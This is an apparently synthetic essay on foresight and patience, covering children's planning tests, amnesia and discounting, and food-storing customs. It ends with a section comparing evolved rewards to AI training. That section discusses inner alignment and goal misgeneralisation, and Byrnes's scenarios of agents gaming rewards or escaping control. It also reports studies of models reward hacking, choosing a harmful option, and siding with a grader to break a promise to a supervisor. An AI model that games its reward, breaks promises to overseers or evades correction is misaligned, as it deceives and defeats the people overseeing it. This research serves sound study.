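*Children's mental time travel into the future* (Ayson and Atance, 2024) illustrates the steps with a holiday in Portugal. The traveller simulates days spent outdoors, predicts rain from the time of year, intends to bring suitable clothes, and plans by packing a raincoat. The farmer can go through the same steps for several possible winters at once. Suppose she needs 60 sacks of grain for a mild winter and 100 for a severe one, and hears in autumn that the next valley has lost its harvest. She can work out that there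 will be no grain to buy in spring, so she stores 100, whereas an inborn reward for burying food can't change in response to such news.

Other clever animals often miss plans that look obvious to us. In *Instinct vs. Insight*, Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley describe two dolphins that had learned to get a fish by dropping a weight into a box and then poking in a stick within about fifteen seconds. When the experimenters put the stick more than 80 feet away, the dolphins never fetched it first. They still dropped the weight, found the box's door shut when they came back, and eventually gave up.

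### When children begin to prepare

Psychologists have turned Tulving's story of the girl and the spoon into tests for young children. *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* describes a test in which three- and four-year-olds used a key to open a box of stickers. The experimenter then swapped the key for a broken one, showed the child that it didn't work, and took the child to another room to play for 15 minutes. There the child saw four keys of different shapes. According to *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, four-year-olds chose the right key to take back, but three-year-olds did not.

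Many four-year-olds can also prepare for an event that is not the next one. In *Foresight beyond the very next event*, children had to put an object in a bucket and save it for a later return to the room they had started in. They performed well above chance, though worse than when they were going straight back.

The age at which children show foresight depends on the test. *How do episodic and semantic memory contribute to episodic foresight* reports an experiment in which children looked at pictures of places such as a waterfall or a desert and chose one of three things to take there. Three-year-olds chose correctly 74 per cent of the time, four-year-olds 91 per cent and five-year-olds 97 per cent. Guessing would give 33 per cent. Some of these children had presumably never been to a desert, so the experiment comes close to testing whether children can plan for a need they have never experienced.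 But a child who knows that raincoats go with water could choose correctly without imagining getting wet.

Only one key in the key test was worth having, and the study that Boeckle and colleagues cite suggests that this makes the choice too easy for children under five. The age at which children reliably choose an object for its future use is therefore more safely estimated as five than four.

Even then, children seldom prepare for things by themselves. Ayson and Atance asked ten mothers to record for a week whatever their children said or did about the future. The twelve children were three, four, six or seven years old. Of the 215 examples, 204 were things the children said and 11 were things they did, such as collecting toys for a car journey. One child accounted for 70 of the examples. The children mostly wanted information or help from a parent, and Ayson and Atance suggest that children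 don't yet control enough of their own lives to act for the future.

*“These pretzels are making me thirsty” so I’ll have water tomorrow* discusses evidence that a strong present state such as thirst distorts even adults' predictions of what they will want later. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is therefore slightly true of humans. We can act for a need we don't yet feel, but our current needs influence how we judge it.

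### How steeply people discount

Psychologists usually measure human patience by offering a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, and adjusting the smaller sum until the person finds the two equally attractive. Suppose someone is indifferent between $80 now and $100 in a year. The hyperbolic formula used for pigeons gives this person a $k$ of about 0.0007 per day. At that rate, a nut worth 10 in 100 days would be worth about 9.4 today, so someone this patient about food would easily choose to store it.

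People also discount small sums more steeply than large ones. Researchers often summarise a person's choices as the area under the discounting curve, which is 1 for someone who doesn't discount and close to 0 for someone who cares only about the present. In *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking* (Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues, 2021), healthy adults averaged 0.53 for a large reward of about $2,000 and 0.39 for a small one of about $100.

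These figures exaggerate the difference between people and pigeons because the money is usually hypothetical and nobody has to sit through the delay. In *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting*, Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023) tested delays that people did have to sit through. Participants could see a photograph partly hidden by black lines straight away, or the whole photograph after 1 to 25 seconds. Healthy adults gave up some of the picture to avoid waiting a few seconds, so the patience people show about money over several years does not extend to all waiting.

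### Imagining the future makes people more patient

In a typical experiment, people name events they expect at various times, such as a birthday party in a month. Before choosing between money now and money in a month, they see a reminder of the party and picture it. Psychologists call picturing a future event in this way episodic future thinking.

*Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, by Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit, combined 174 results from 48 articles. Imagining the future made people more patient by 0.44 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.55). If patience is normally distributed, the average person who imagined the future was more patient than about 67 per cent of those who did not. The effect was larger when the imagined event was pleasant, vivid and connected with the delayed reward, and in groups that tend to choose impulsively.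 Rösch and colleagues included many unpublished experiments, and think it unlikely that people were just doing what they thought the experimenter wanted.

Another review, *A meta-analysis of the effects of episodic future thinking on delay discounting*, found an effect of 0.52 across 47 studies. More recently, *Episodic future thinking improves intertemporal choice and food choice* (Colton, Connors and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of people with higher weight and found benefits for choices about both delayed rewards and food. In *Imagining the future improves saving in preschoolers*, Zhang, Vohs and Carlson (2024) report that imagining the future also helped preschoolers to save.

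A direct replication has also found the effect. *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting* describes three replications. Imagining the future changed people's patience, very closely matching the original result, but thoughts of death and images of poverty did not, although earlier studies had reported that they did. The effect doesn't extend to every kind of choice, though. In *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* (2025), imagining the future had no significant effect on how people valued later years of life against earlier ones.

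Remembering the past is a less reliable substitute. Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *A fragile effect*, had people recall particular past events before they chose. This increased patience on one common measure but not another in their first experiment, and made no difference in their third. Vivid thought in general therefore probably does not explain the whole benefit.

*Bleak Present, Bright Future* reports the most relevant experiments on people facing scarcity, which simulated a sudden loss of income. Such losses usually make people discount the future more steeply, even though a poor household may have the most to gain from a reserve. Imagining the future reduced both participants' discounting and their demand for food. But the loss of income was imaginary, and imagining the future can't help a family save if it has nothing left over.

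### Patience in people who cannot imagine their future

These experiments suggest that imagining the future can increase patience, but people might be patient without doing so. People with amnesia provide a harder test of whether patience depends on imagining the future. A man known as K.C. lost his memory of every event in his life after a motorcycle accident. When Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. didn't know and described his mind as blank. He compared the feeling to looking for a chair in an empty room.

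In *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, Kwan (2015) gave K.C. and five other people with amnesia hypothetical choices between money now and $100 or $2,000 after delays of one week to ten years. All six had trouble describing future events in detail, but they discounted the delayed money much as 20 healthy adults did. The least patient score among the six was 0.66 standard deviations below the healthy average. K.C. scored almost exactly at the average for $100 and slightly above it for $2,000.

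Kwan also asked them how they had decided. One man, D.A., estimated inflation and interest rates, and most of the others relied on a gut feeling. K.C. couldn't imagine ways of spending the money and said he supposed he would put it in the bank. None of the six reported picturing, while they were choosing, how they might spend it.

People can therefore be patient about money without imagining a particular future event. General knowledge, such as knowing that money can be kept for later and that a larger sum buys more, seems to be enough. Imagining the future may itself depend on general knowledge. Pendleton and Clayton describe people with semantic dementia, who lose general knowledge but remember recent events fairly well. When they try to imagine the future, their descriptions are fragmented and implausible.

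Kwan's result doesn't show whether people could become patient without ever having been able to imagine the future, because K.C. had learned about money and banks before his accident. Testing someone who has had severe amnesia since early childhood would be a better way to find out. Some of the other participants may have been able to imagine more than the first tests suggested. In a later experiment, which did not include K.C., three of five people described future events in more detail when Kwan reminded them of an event in their own lives instead of giving them a single word such as "lemon".

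Amnesia does affect choices when people experience the delay. In the experiment with photographs, seven people with amnesia chose normally between sums of money but kept choosing to wait for the whole picture even as the wait grew longer. They apparently struggled to adjust to the length of the delay, perhaps because each choice has to draw on recent experience of waiting.

Studies disagree on whether reminding people with amnesia of a future event can make them more patient. Kwan, Craver and colleagues concluded that it can in *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, but Daniela Palombo and colleagues found no such effect in a similar group in 2015. Kwan and colleagues suggest that the instructions explain the difference. Palombo's participants had to imagine spending a stated sum in a generic scene, such as $42 at a theatre in two months, whereas Kwan's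 only had to think of an event from their own plans, which might require only general knowledge.

Kwan's six participants also varied widely in their response to the reminders. K.C.'s response was 1.76 standard deviations below the healthy average, and a man called B.L. was 1.20 above it. In Ciaramelli and colleagues' study, reminders increased the area under healthy adults' discounting curves by an average of 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If Kwan's healthy group was similar, the reminders would have had almost no effect on K.C., whose area would have changed by about −0.04, and a large effect on B.L., whose area would have grown by about 0.46.

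Ciaramelli and colleagues mainly studied twelve people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps to judge how much a reward is worth. These people discounted large rewards more steeply than healthy adults did, so the damage reduced patience in a way that amnesia did not. They are also poor at imagining future events, but reminders still increased the area under their discounting curve by 0.17. These results fit the view that patience about money depends more on valuing a later reward than on picturing the day it arrives.

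A farmer with K.C.'s amnesia could probably still know that grain runs short in spring and prefer saving grain in autumn to feasting on it, but he might need someone to remind him to store it.

### Why some societies store food

General knowledge can come from other people, so a person can prepare for a shortage without having lived through one. Whether people store food also depends on the society they live in. In 1982 the anthropologist James Woodburn distinguished immediate-return foragers, who eat most of their food soon after they get it, from delayed-return societies, in which people do work that benefits them later. The Hadza of Tanzania are one of his immediate-return examples, while the peoples of the Pacific coast of North America who dried salmon for the winter had a delayed-return economy. Both groups have ordinary human foresight, so foresight alone doesn't lead people to store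 food.

Storing food is less useful where people can find some all year round. It may also be pointless for an individual family if everyone has to share. If one family in a camp of ten families dries 100 fish, and custom entitles every family to an equal share, each gets 10. Like a squirrel whose neighbours can find its nuts as easily as it can, the family that stored the food is worse off than the others because it did all the work and got no more to eat. A rule of ownership would fix this, as would a rule that every family must contribute, but predicting the winter more accurately would not.

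The economist Andrea Matranga argued in *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024) that seasons explain why people began to farm. After the last Ice Age, the difference between summer and winter increased in some parts of the world. Foragers who could not escape the lean season by moving had a reason to settle in one place and store wild food. Once they had settled, they had less to lose by farming, because they had already given up the benefits of moving around. Matranga compared past climates with the dates when farming began, and found that people invented and adopted farming earlier in more seasonal places.

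A steadier food supply could explain why people took up farming even though early farmers often ate worse than foragers. Suppose a forager eats 9 units of food a day in the good half of the year and 1 in the bad half, while a farmer with a store eats 4.5 all year. The forager averages 5 units, so the farmer eats 10 per cent less. But an extra unit matters most to someone who is hungry. If the reward from a day's food is the square root of the amount, the farmer is better off, with an average reward of about 2.12 compared with the forager's (3 + 1)/2 = 2.

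Archaeology provides some evidence that people stored cereals before domesticating them. In 2009 Ian Kuijt and Bill Finlayson described purpose-built granaries at Dhra', near the Dead Sea in Jordan, that were about 11,300 years old. The people who built them stored wild cereals.

None of this shows how individuals decided to store food. We would expect a link between seasons and farming if people foresaw winter, but also if they copied successful neighbours or if groups without stores died out.

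### Rules that outlast anyone's memory

In Genesis, Joseph predicts a famine and has Egypt store a fifth of each harvest during seven good years. The farmers can prepare for the famine by obeying him, without any foresight of their own. Real farmers may likewise fill a common granary because their parents did, or because the village punishes those who don't.

An individual's rewards can explain why a farmer follows such a rule, since she gains approval and avoids punishment. They are much worse at explaining why the rule exists. Suppose storing grain costs a farmer 1 unit a year and saves 100 units in a famine that comes every 50 years. Storing is clearly worthwhile, because over 50 years it costs 50 and saves 100. Now suppose the farmer learns only from her own results, moving her estimate of the value of storing a tenth of the way towards each year's outcome. By the end of a long run of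 good years the estimate is close to −1. The famine raises it to about 9. After that, each good year lowers it again:

$$v_t = -1 + 10 \times 0.9^{\,t}$$

Here $v_t$ is the estimate $t$ years after the famine. It falls below zero after 22 years, so she stops storing grain 28 years before the next famine. A custom of storing a fifth of the harvest could preserve the lesson longer than her own learning would.

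The custom itself might have come from one person's foresight, from survivors who taught their children, or from the disappearance of villages that stored too little. The last resembles natural selection of inborn rewards, because people can follow the rule without knowing what it is for. But customs can change much faster than genes, and people can discuss them. For example, a villager who hears why her grandparents built the granary can ask whether it is still large enough.

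Pendleton and Clayton use the term "transpersonal extended mental time travel" for the way communication lets people plan together across generations, helped by shared tools such as calendars. The term describes how people plan together but not what motivates them to do it. People may learn some things from others without any reward. A child can learn how to dry grain by watching, much as Tolman's rats learned their maze before it contained food. Reward may matter only when the child decides whether to dry the grain.

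### Dread, relief and pride

Someone who thinks reward explains all of this could point to the farmer's feelings. She dreads a famine, feels relief when the granary is full, and is proud when her neighbours admire it. These feelings come long before any famine, so they could make even an impatient person prepare.

Suppose a farmer loses 1 unit of reward by filling her granary today, but would lose 100 units in a famine 100 days from now if she left it empty. With a daily discount factor of 0.95, the famine counts for only 0.59 units today, so she does nothing. But if she also loses 0.1 units a day to worry while the granary is empty, the discounted worry over those 100 days adds up to about 2 units, so she fills the granary to stop worrying.

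There is evidence that people pay to avoid dread. They generally discount future losses less steeply than future gains, and a leading explanation is that waiting for something bad is unpleasant in itself. In *The sign effect in temporal discounting does not require the hippocampus* (Patt, Strang and Verfaellie, 2024), people chose between losing various sums now and losing $100 later. One healthy participant would rather lose $145 at once than $100 later. Ordinary discounting can't explain this, because it makes a later loss less bad than the same loss today.

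Patt and colleagues tested six people with amnesia and found that they discounted losses less than gains, as healthy people do. One would have paid $115 to avoid a later loss of $100. The team had expected a weaker effect, since people with amnesia can't easily imagine how the wait would feel. The group was too small to reveal a modest difference from healthy people, and the money was hypothetical. Still, someone can apparently take dread into account by knowing a general fact about themselves, such as that they hate waiting for bad news.

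Craver, Cova and colleagues tested a similar claim about regret in *An Allais paradox without mental time travel*. People often choose a guaranteed gain over a gamble in ways that are irrational under standard decision theory. One explanation is that they imagine how much they would regret losing the gamble. If so, people whose amnesia leaves them unable to imagine their own futures should not make such choices, but they did. Either people can take future regret into account without imagining it, or regret is the wrong explanation.

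Regret and dread also differ in when people feel them. A person choosing a gamble predicts regret but doesn't yet feel it, whereas a worried farmer feels dread now, so only dread is literally a present reward or punishment. Even dread partly concerns the future, because most of the bad days that filling the granary prevents are still to come.

Dread can't replace foresight, because the farmer has to believe that a famine is possible before she can dread it. An inborn reward for burying nuts, by contrast, would work in a squirrel that knew nothing about winter. Pride is more like the squirrel's reward, since a farmer could fill her granary purely for her neighbours' admiration, without ever thinking about famine.

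If our only evidence for dread is that people store grain, calling dread their reward just renames the storing. The same circularity objection applies to the squirrel's reward. The hypothesis is informative if we can measure dread separately from the storing. In a brain-imaging study that Patt and colleagues cite, people who discounted losses less than gains showed stronger responses in the striatum when a loss was further away, which the researchers interpreted as dread. This is useful evidence, but it depends on inferring an emotion from brain activity.

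A better test would be whether each feeling predicts behaviour other than storing. A farmer who stores grain to escape dread should also be tempted to avoid looking into a granary that might be half empty, because not knowing can relieve dread too, whereas a farmer who cares only about having enough to eat should want to look. A farmer who stores out of pride should put more work into a granary that her neighbours can see than into an equally useful one behind the house.

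## What evolved rewards suggest about trained AI systems

Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, yet people want sugar, sex and admiration. Some AI researchers take this as a warning that an AI system could end up pursuing something other than what its engineers scored, since training also keeps whatever scores well.

### From taste buds to training

The inference has five steps:

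1. Selection favoured organisms for one thing, their fitness.
2. It produced organisms that pursue other things, such as sweet food and sex, because pursuing them raised fitness in ancestral conditions.
3. When conditions changed, the organisms went on pursuing the same things, even where this no longer raised fitness.
4. Training an AI system resembles selection, because it changes the system little by little in whatever direction improves its score on an objective.
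5. Training on one objective may therefore produce a system that pursues another, and this may become visible only when conditions change.

The first three steps appear in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. He points out that sugar and fat were scarce fifty thousand years ago, and that human taste buds directed people to them. Ice cream now contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment, but taste buds have not changed. Yudkowsky argues that someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. He compares taste buds to a Phillips screwdriver, which won't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw because its purpose existed only in its designer's mind.

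Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, applied the comparison to machine learning. They call the training process the base optimiser. If the trained system itself searches through possible plans for ones that score well on some internal objective, they call it a mesa-optimiser. Many systems work without such a search. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without one, and most organisms, in their account, just carry out rules that evolution selected. A squirrel that planned for winter would have a goal of its own, which could differ from fitness. A squirrel that buries nuts by a fixed response would have no such goal, although its behaviour could still become useless.

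Inner alignment is the problem of making a mesa-optimiser's goal match the training objective. Outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective match what the programmers want. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate a failure of inner alignment with an imagined agent that gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze. During training every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might skilfully find its way to the red objects.

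Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. It can support little more than this, because a single example shows that a search for one thing can produce a planner that wants something else, but not how often this happens.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the paraphrase of their core argument in Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), we can know how selection or training shaped a mind and still have little idea what it will want in other conditions. For example, hardly anyone could have foreseen people's fondness for ice cream, artificial sweeteners and contraceptive sex, or the peacock's fondness for an enormous bright tail. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* adds that engineers know even less about how a model's billions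 of weights affect its behaviour than biologists know about predicting behaviour from DNA. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

The evolutionary examples don't adequately support the claim about unpredictability. Where calories are scarce, a taste for sugar is easy to predict, and ice cream mostly satisfies that taste. But evolved rewards can surprise researchers, as the enjoyment of movement did in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation.

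*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes the third step instead. Humans are an enormous success by the number of copies of their genes, so the mismatch between their desires and fitness has done little harm to their fitness. This is a fair reply to anyone who cites evolution as an example of total failure. But the number of copies shows only how well human desires have served fitness so far, not whether people want fitness. A squirrel that simply likes burying nuts can also leave plenty of descendants, as long as the winters don't change.

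### Does selection correspond to training or to the programmer?

The main objection concerns the fourth step. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) disputes the prediction that an AI system's capabilities will suddenly outrun its training, as human civilisation outran evolution, but the reasoning also applies to goals. A reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, quotes the central passage, where Pope argues that the animals of one generation take many billions of learning steps between them over their lifetimes, and that everything they learned is lost when they die. Selection only slightly changes the balance of inherited traits in the next generation.

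Natural selection never trains an adult's behaviour directly, whereas AI training does train a network's behaviour directly. It usually does this by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to improve its score and keeps the adjustments. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* argues that selection is more like choosing a network's structure, starting weights and learning rule, and that gradient descent is more like the learning that follows.

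On this view, a person who loves ice cream is a poor example of training gone wrong. The person tasted ice cream, got a reward and learned to want more, which is what we would expect of a learner with that reward function. The two ways of matching evolution to AI compare as follows:

| In evolution | If selection corresponds to training | If selection corresponds to the programmers |
|---|---|---|
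| Fitness | The training objective | What the programmers want |
| Evolved reward function | The goal the system acquires | The reward function the programmers write |
| Learning during one life | What the system does or learns after training | Training |
| A taste for sugar that now harms fitness | Failure of inner alignment | Failure of outer alignment |

The reply on culture disputes Pope's account of evolutionary history. Human customs are an obvious difficulty for that account, since people in a village can still know how to store grain long after the farmers who learned it have died. Another exchange concerned whether evolution can be evidence at all. Pope had imagined EVO-Inc, a car maker that fits landmines as hubcaps, to argue that we can't learn about ordinary companies from one whose decisions have completely different causes. In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No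 Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, defended some use of the evidence, arguing that if such a company really had come to dominate the market, that would be worth knowing. This seems right, but we still wouldn't know how much we could learn from it about other companies.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, objects to a different assumption, that reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner regrets that this assumption led him to spend thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking. An animal that learns from reward may come to want nuts without any concept of a reward signal, and a program could likewise learn to pursue something without that concept.

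Steven Byrnes also prefers the second mapping but finds it no more comforting. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes expects human-level AI to choose its thoughts and actions with a reward-learning algorithm that runs in real time, as in a brain, rather than to be shaped by reward only from outside, as evolution shaped brains. Such a learner can still acquire the wrong goal. In Byrnes's example, a person avoids an addictive drug because their learned values rate taking it as bad, even though their brain's reward function would rate it as good. Some people even take medicine that stops alcohol or opioids from being rewarding, which in effect edits their own reward function. We approve of this because we see it from the person's side, but an AI that did the same would be changing the reward function its programmer wrote.

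The second mapping therefore has two possible mismatches, while the first has one. The programmers may write a reward that doesn't match what they want, and the agent may learn values that don't match the reward.

### What each mapping predicts about planning ahead

If training corresponds to selection, it could lead a system to make useful preparations without any foresight. Over thousands of training runs, the system might come to store things at a certain cue, just as squirrels evolved over thousands of winters to bury nuts when the days shorten. If training produced a planner instead, how far ahead it planned and what it planned for would be by-products of training that nobody had chosen.

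If programmers play the role of natural selection, they choose the reward function and the discount factor, which gives them some control over the agent's planning horizon. They can reward each preparation immediately, as with internal rewards for bounded agents, or reward only the result and leave the agent to find the means. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes evolution as having taken the second approach with hunger, supplying the drive and leaving a person to work out how to satisfy it by opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. Rewarding only the result allows more inventive plans, but the designer can't predict them.

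Suppose that during training, a program filled a warehouse every October and a rush of orders followed every January. After training, it learns one September that there will be no rush. A program with a fixed response to October, or with an immediate reward for each box stored, will still fill the warehouse, while one that plans for January's sales will leave it empty. We could not tell from the training record which program we had. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training but to different behaviour elsewhere. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system stays capable in the new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

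*Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated agent faced scarcity directly. The agent earned reward by chopping down trees in a small grid world. While it was still clumsy, chopping faster always brought more reward, so it learned to chop as fast as possible. Once it was skilled enough, it cut down the whole forest and then went a long time without reward. Eventually it learned to chop at a sustainable rate. The agent could learn from the famine it had caused because it survived, which a squirrel without a store of food would not.

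### Rewards from the world, chosen by the user

In 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton, who helped make the squirrel argument in *Reward is enough*, proposed a way to steer agents that learn from reward. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, their chapter, predicts that agents will acquire superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience rather than from human data. The rewards would be grounded, meaning they come from things measured in the world, such as profits, exam results, energy consumption or hunger. Silver and Sutton repeat the idea that a single such reward might be enough to produce broad intelligence, but they accept that an agent with one fixed reward couldn't serve whatever goal a user had.

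Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, quotes Silver and Sutton's solution. A neural network would choose and combine grounded signals to suit the user's request. For "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on the user's heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. For "help me learn Spanish", it might be the user's exam results. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would use this feedback to adjust the reward. As in Singh and colleagues' account of optimal rewards, one loop trains the agent on the reward and the other adjusts the reward. User satisfaction takes the place of evolutionary fitness, so the user's feedback would in effect shape the agent's reward as natural selection shaped the squirrel's.

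Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in this way but thinks the plan would fail. An agent could get more reward by forcing the user to exercise for ever, strapping the step counter to a paint shaker, or bribing whoever runs the Spanish exam. Silver had suggested in a podcast that an agent rewarded for human well-being would change course as soon as it caused distress. Byrnes answers that it could instead force people to produce signals of happiness. He also argues that letting the user's feedback choose among many reward functions doesn't help if every one of them leads to dangerous behaviour.

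The feedback would probably correct a fault like the paint shaker, because the user would notice that they were no fitter and report this, and the network would then give less weight to the step counter. It would work badly against a plan that takes away the user's power to give feedback, because the correction would come too late, as it does for a squirrel in its first winter. An agent's learned values also judge a new plan before any reward for it arrives, so they can approve a disastrous plan that the reward function would have punished. How much weight the objection deserves depends on whether agents become good enough at planning to evade their programmers' control. Byrnes expects that they will, but concedes that until then programmers can keep switching agents off and correcting them.

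One remedy is to reward only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. An agent with that reward has little reason to seize control of anything, but also no reason to make good long-term plans, which were a main attraction of the proposal. A squirrel with an inborn reward for burying avoids this trade-off, since it prepares for winter without a long-term goal. This works because natural selection had already tied the reward to a useful short-term act. Programmers who want an agent to invent new strategies can't do the same, because they don't know in advance which steps to reward.

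In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a talk published in December 2025, Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably have a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximise it. The choice of reward matters a great deal, since AlphaZero would become superb at losing if we gave it +1 for losing and −1 for winning. But a reward function can respond only to what it detects, so the sensible-sounding rule "punish lying" is in practice the same as "punish getting caught lying".

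Byrnes wants neuroscientists to help by studying the hypothalamus and brainstem, which seem to compute the brain's inborn rewards. Human rewards lead at least some people to be compassionate and follow norms, and nobody knows how. Byrnes's earlier essay suggests a design based on bird brains, in which different parts receive different reward signals. For example, an AI system that invents solar panels might have a separate reward for the part that chooses its words, so that it gains nothing from misleading people about its designs.

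It is unclear how much of this applies to current language models. *Foom & Doom 2*, also by Byrnes, bases the worry on reward functions written in code, whereas a reader commenting on the talk notes that developers now have one language model reward another by interpreting a written set of principles. This makes it easier for developers to state what they want, but the trained model can learn to predict the grading model's judgements.

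### What current models learn to pursue

A model trained with reward might pursue the intended goal, something that correlated with reward during training, or the reward itself. Three studies from 2026 help distinguish these possibilities.

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained language models on 1,266 school mathematics problems, each rewritten as a question with four options, and rewarded correct answers. They deliberately made option A correct every time, so that choosing A, a correlate of the goal, earned the same reward as solving the problem. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94 per cent of the time, and its accuracy fell from 82 to 31 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Larger models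 from the Qwen2.5 family mostly went on solving the problems, so the same reward had different effects on different models.

Some models could still do the mathematics. Mishra and colleagues used a language model as a judge and estimated that one small Qwen model reached the right answer in its reasoning and then chose a wrong option on about 66 per cent of the problems. A simpler check for the correct number in the reasoning gave only 19 per cent, so the true rate is uncertain. The preference for A also extended to a question about a harmful act, where another small Qwen model chose the harmful option in 84 per cent of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. Choosing A is closer to a fixed response than to a goal, and it involved no planning. But it does confirm that a reward can be right in every training example and still reinforce the wrong behaviour.

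Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether we can predict what agents learn from rewards. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents again with a different object, and tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen. The agents chose consistently enough that scores for how much an agent preferred each object correctly predicted which one it would choose more often in about 90 per cent of pairs left out of the calculation. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, and preferences from the first period of training persisted after the second.

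Brown and Young could also predict many of these preferences from an agent's training history, using a simple model based partly on theories of associative learning in animals. This counts against the claim that we can learn little from a system's training about what it will pursue outside training, though the evidence covers only small agents in mazes with a few colours and shapes.

The third possibility, that a model pursues reward itself, is harder to test. A model that tries to please its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands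 of invented documents according to which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. For a style $f$, they then calculated

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader prefers } f) - R(\text{grader prefers the alternative})$$

where $R$ is the percentage of answers written in style $f$. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, one that always follows users has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0.

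They applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in some tests but doubtful in others.

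In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. If the documents had described the grader as rewarding completed tasks and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, a late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when the roles were reversed. For an early version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests were also more sensitive to the grader. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in one case and from 2 to 15 in another.

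This is good evidence that training with reward can make a model care about what its grader rewards, but it comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The method can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Similarly, a raven that picks a stone over food might value the stone itself or the meal it will bring.

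Evolution gives little guidance here, because no animal senses fitness and most have no concept of it. People do have the concept, but few try to maximise their number of descendants. The late version of o3 treated its grader differently from how people treat fitness, perhaps because satisfying the grader had brought reward across many tasks, making its approval something like a secondary reward. Our ancestors got no such reward for thinking about fitness.
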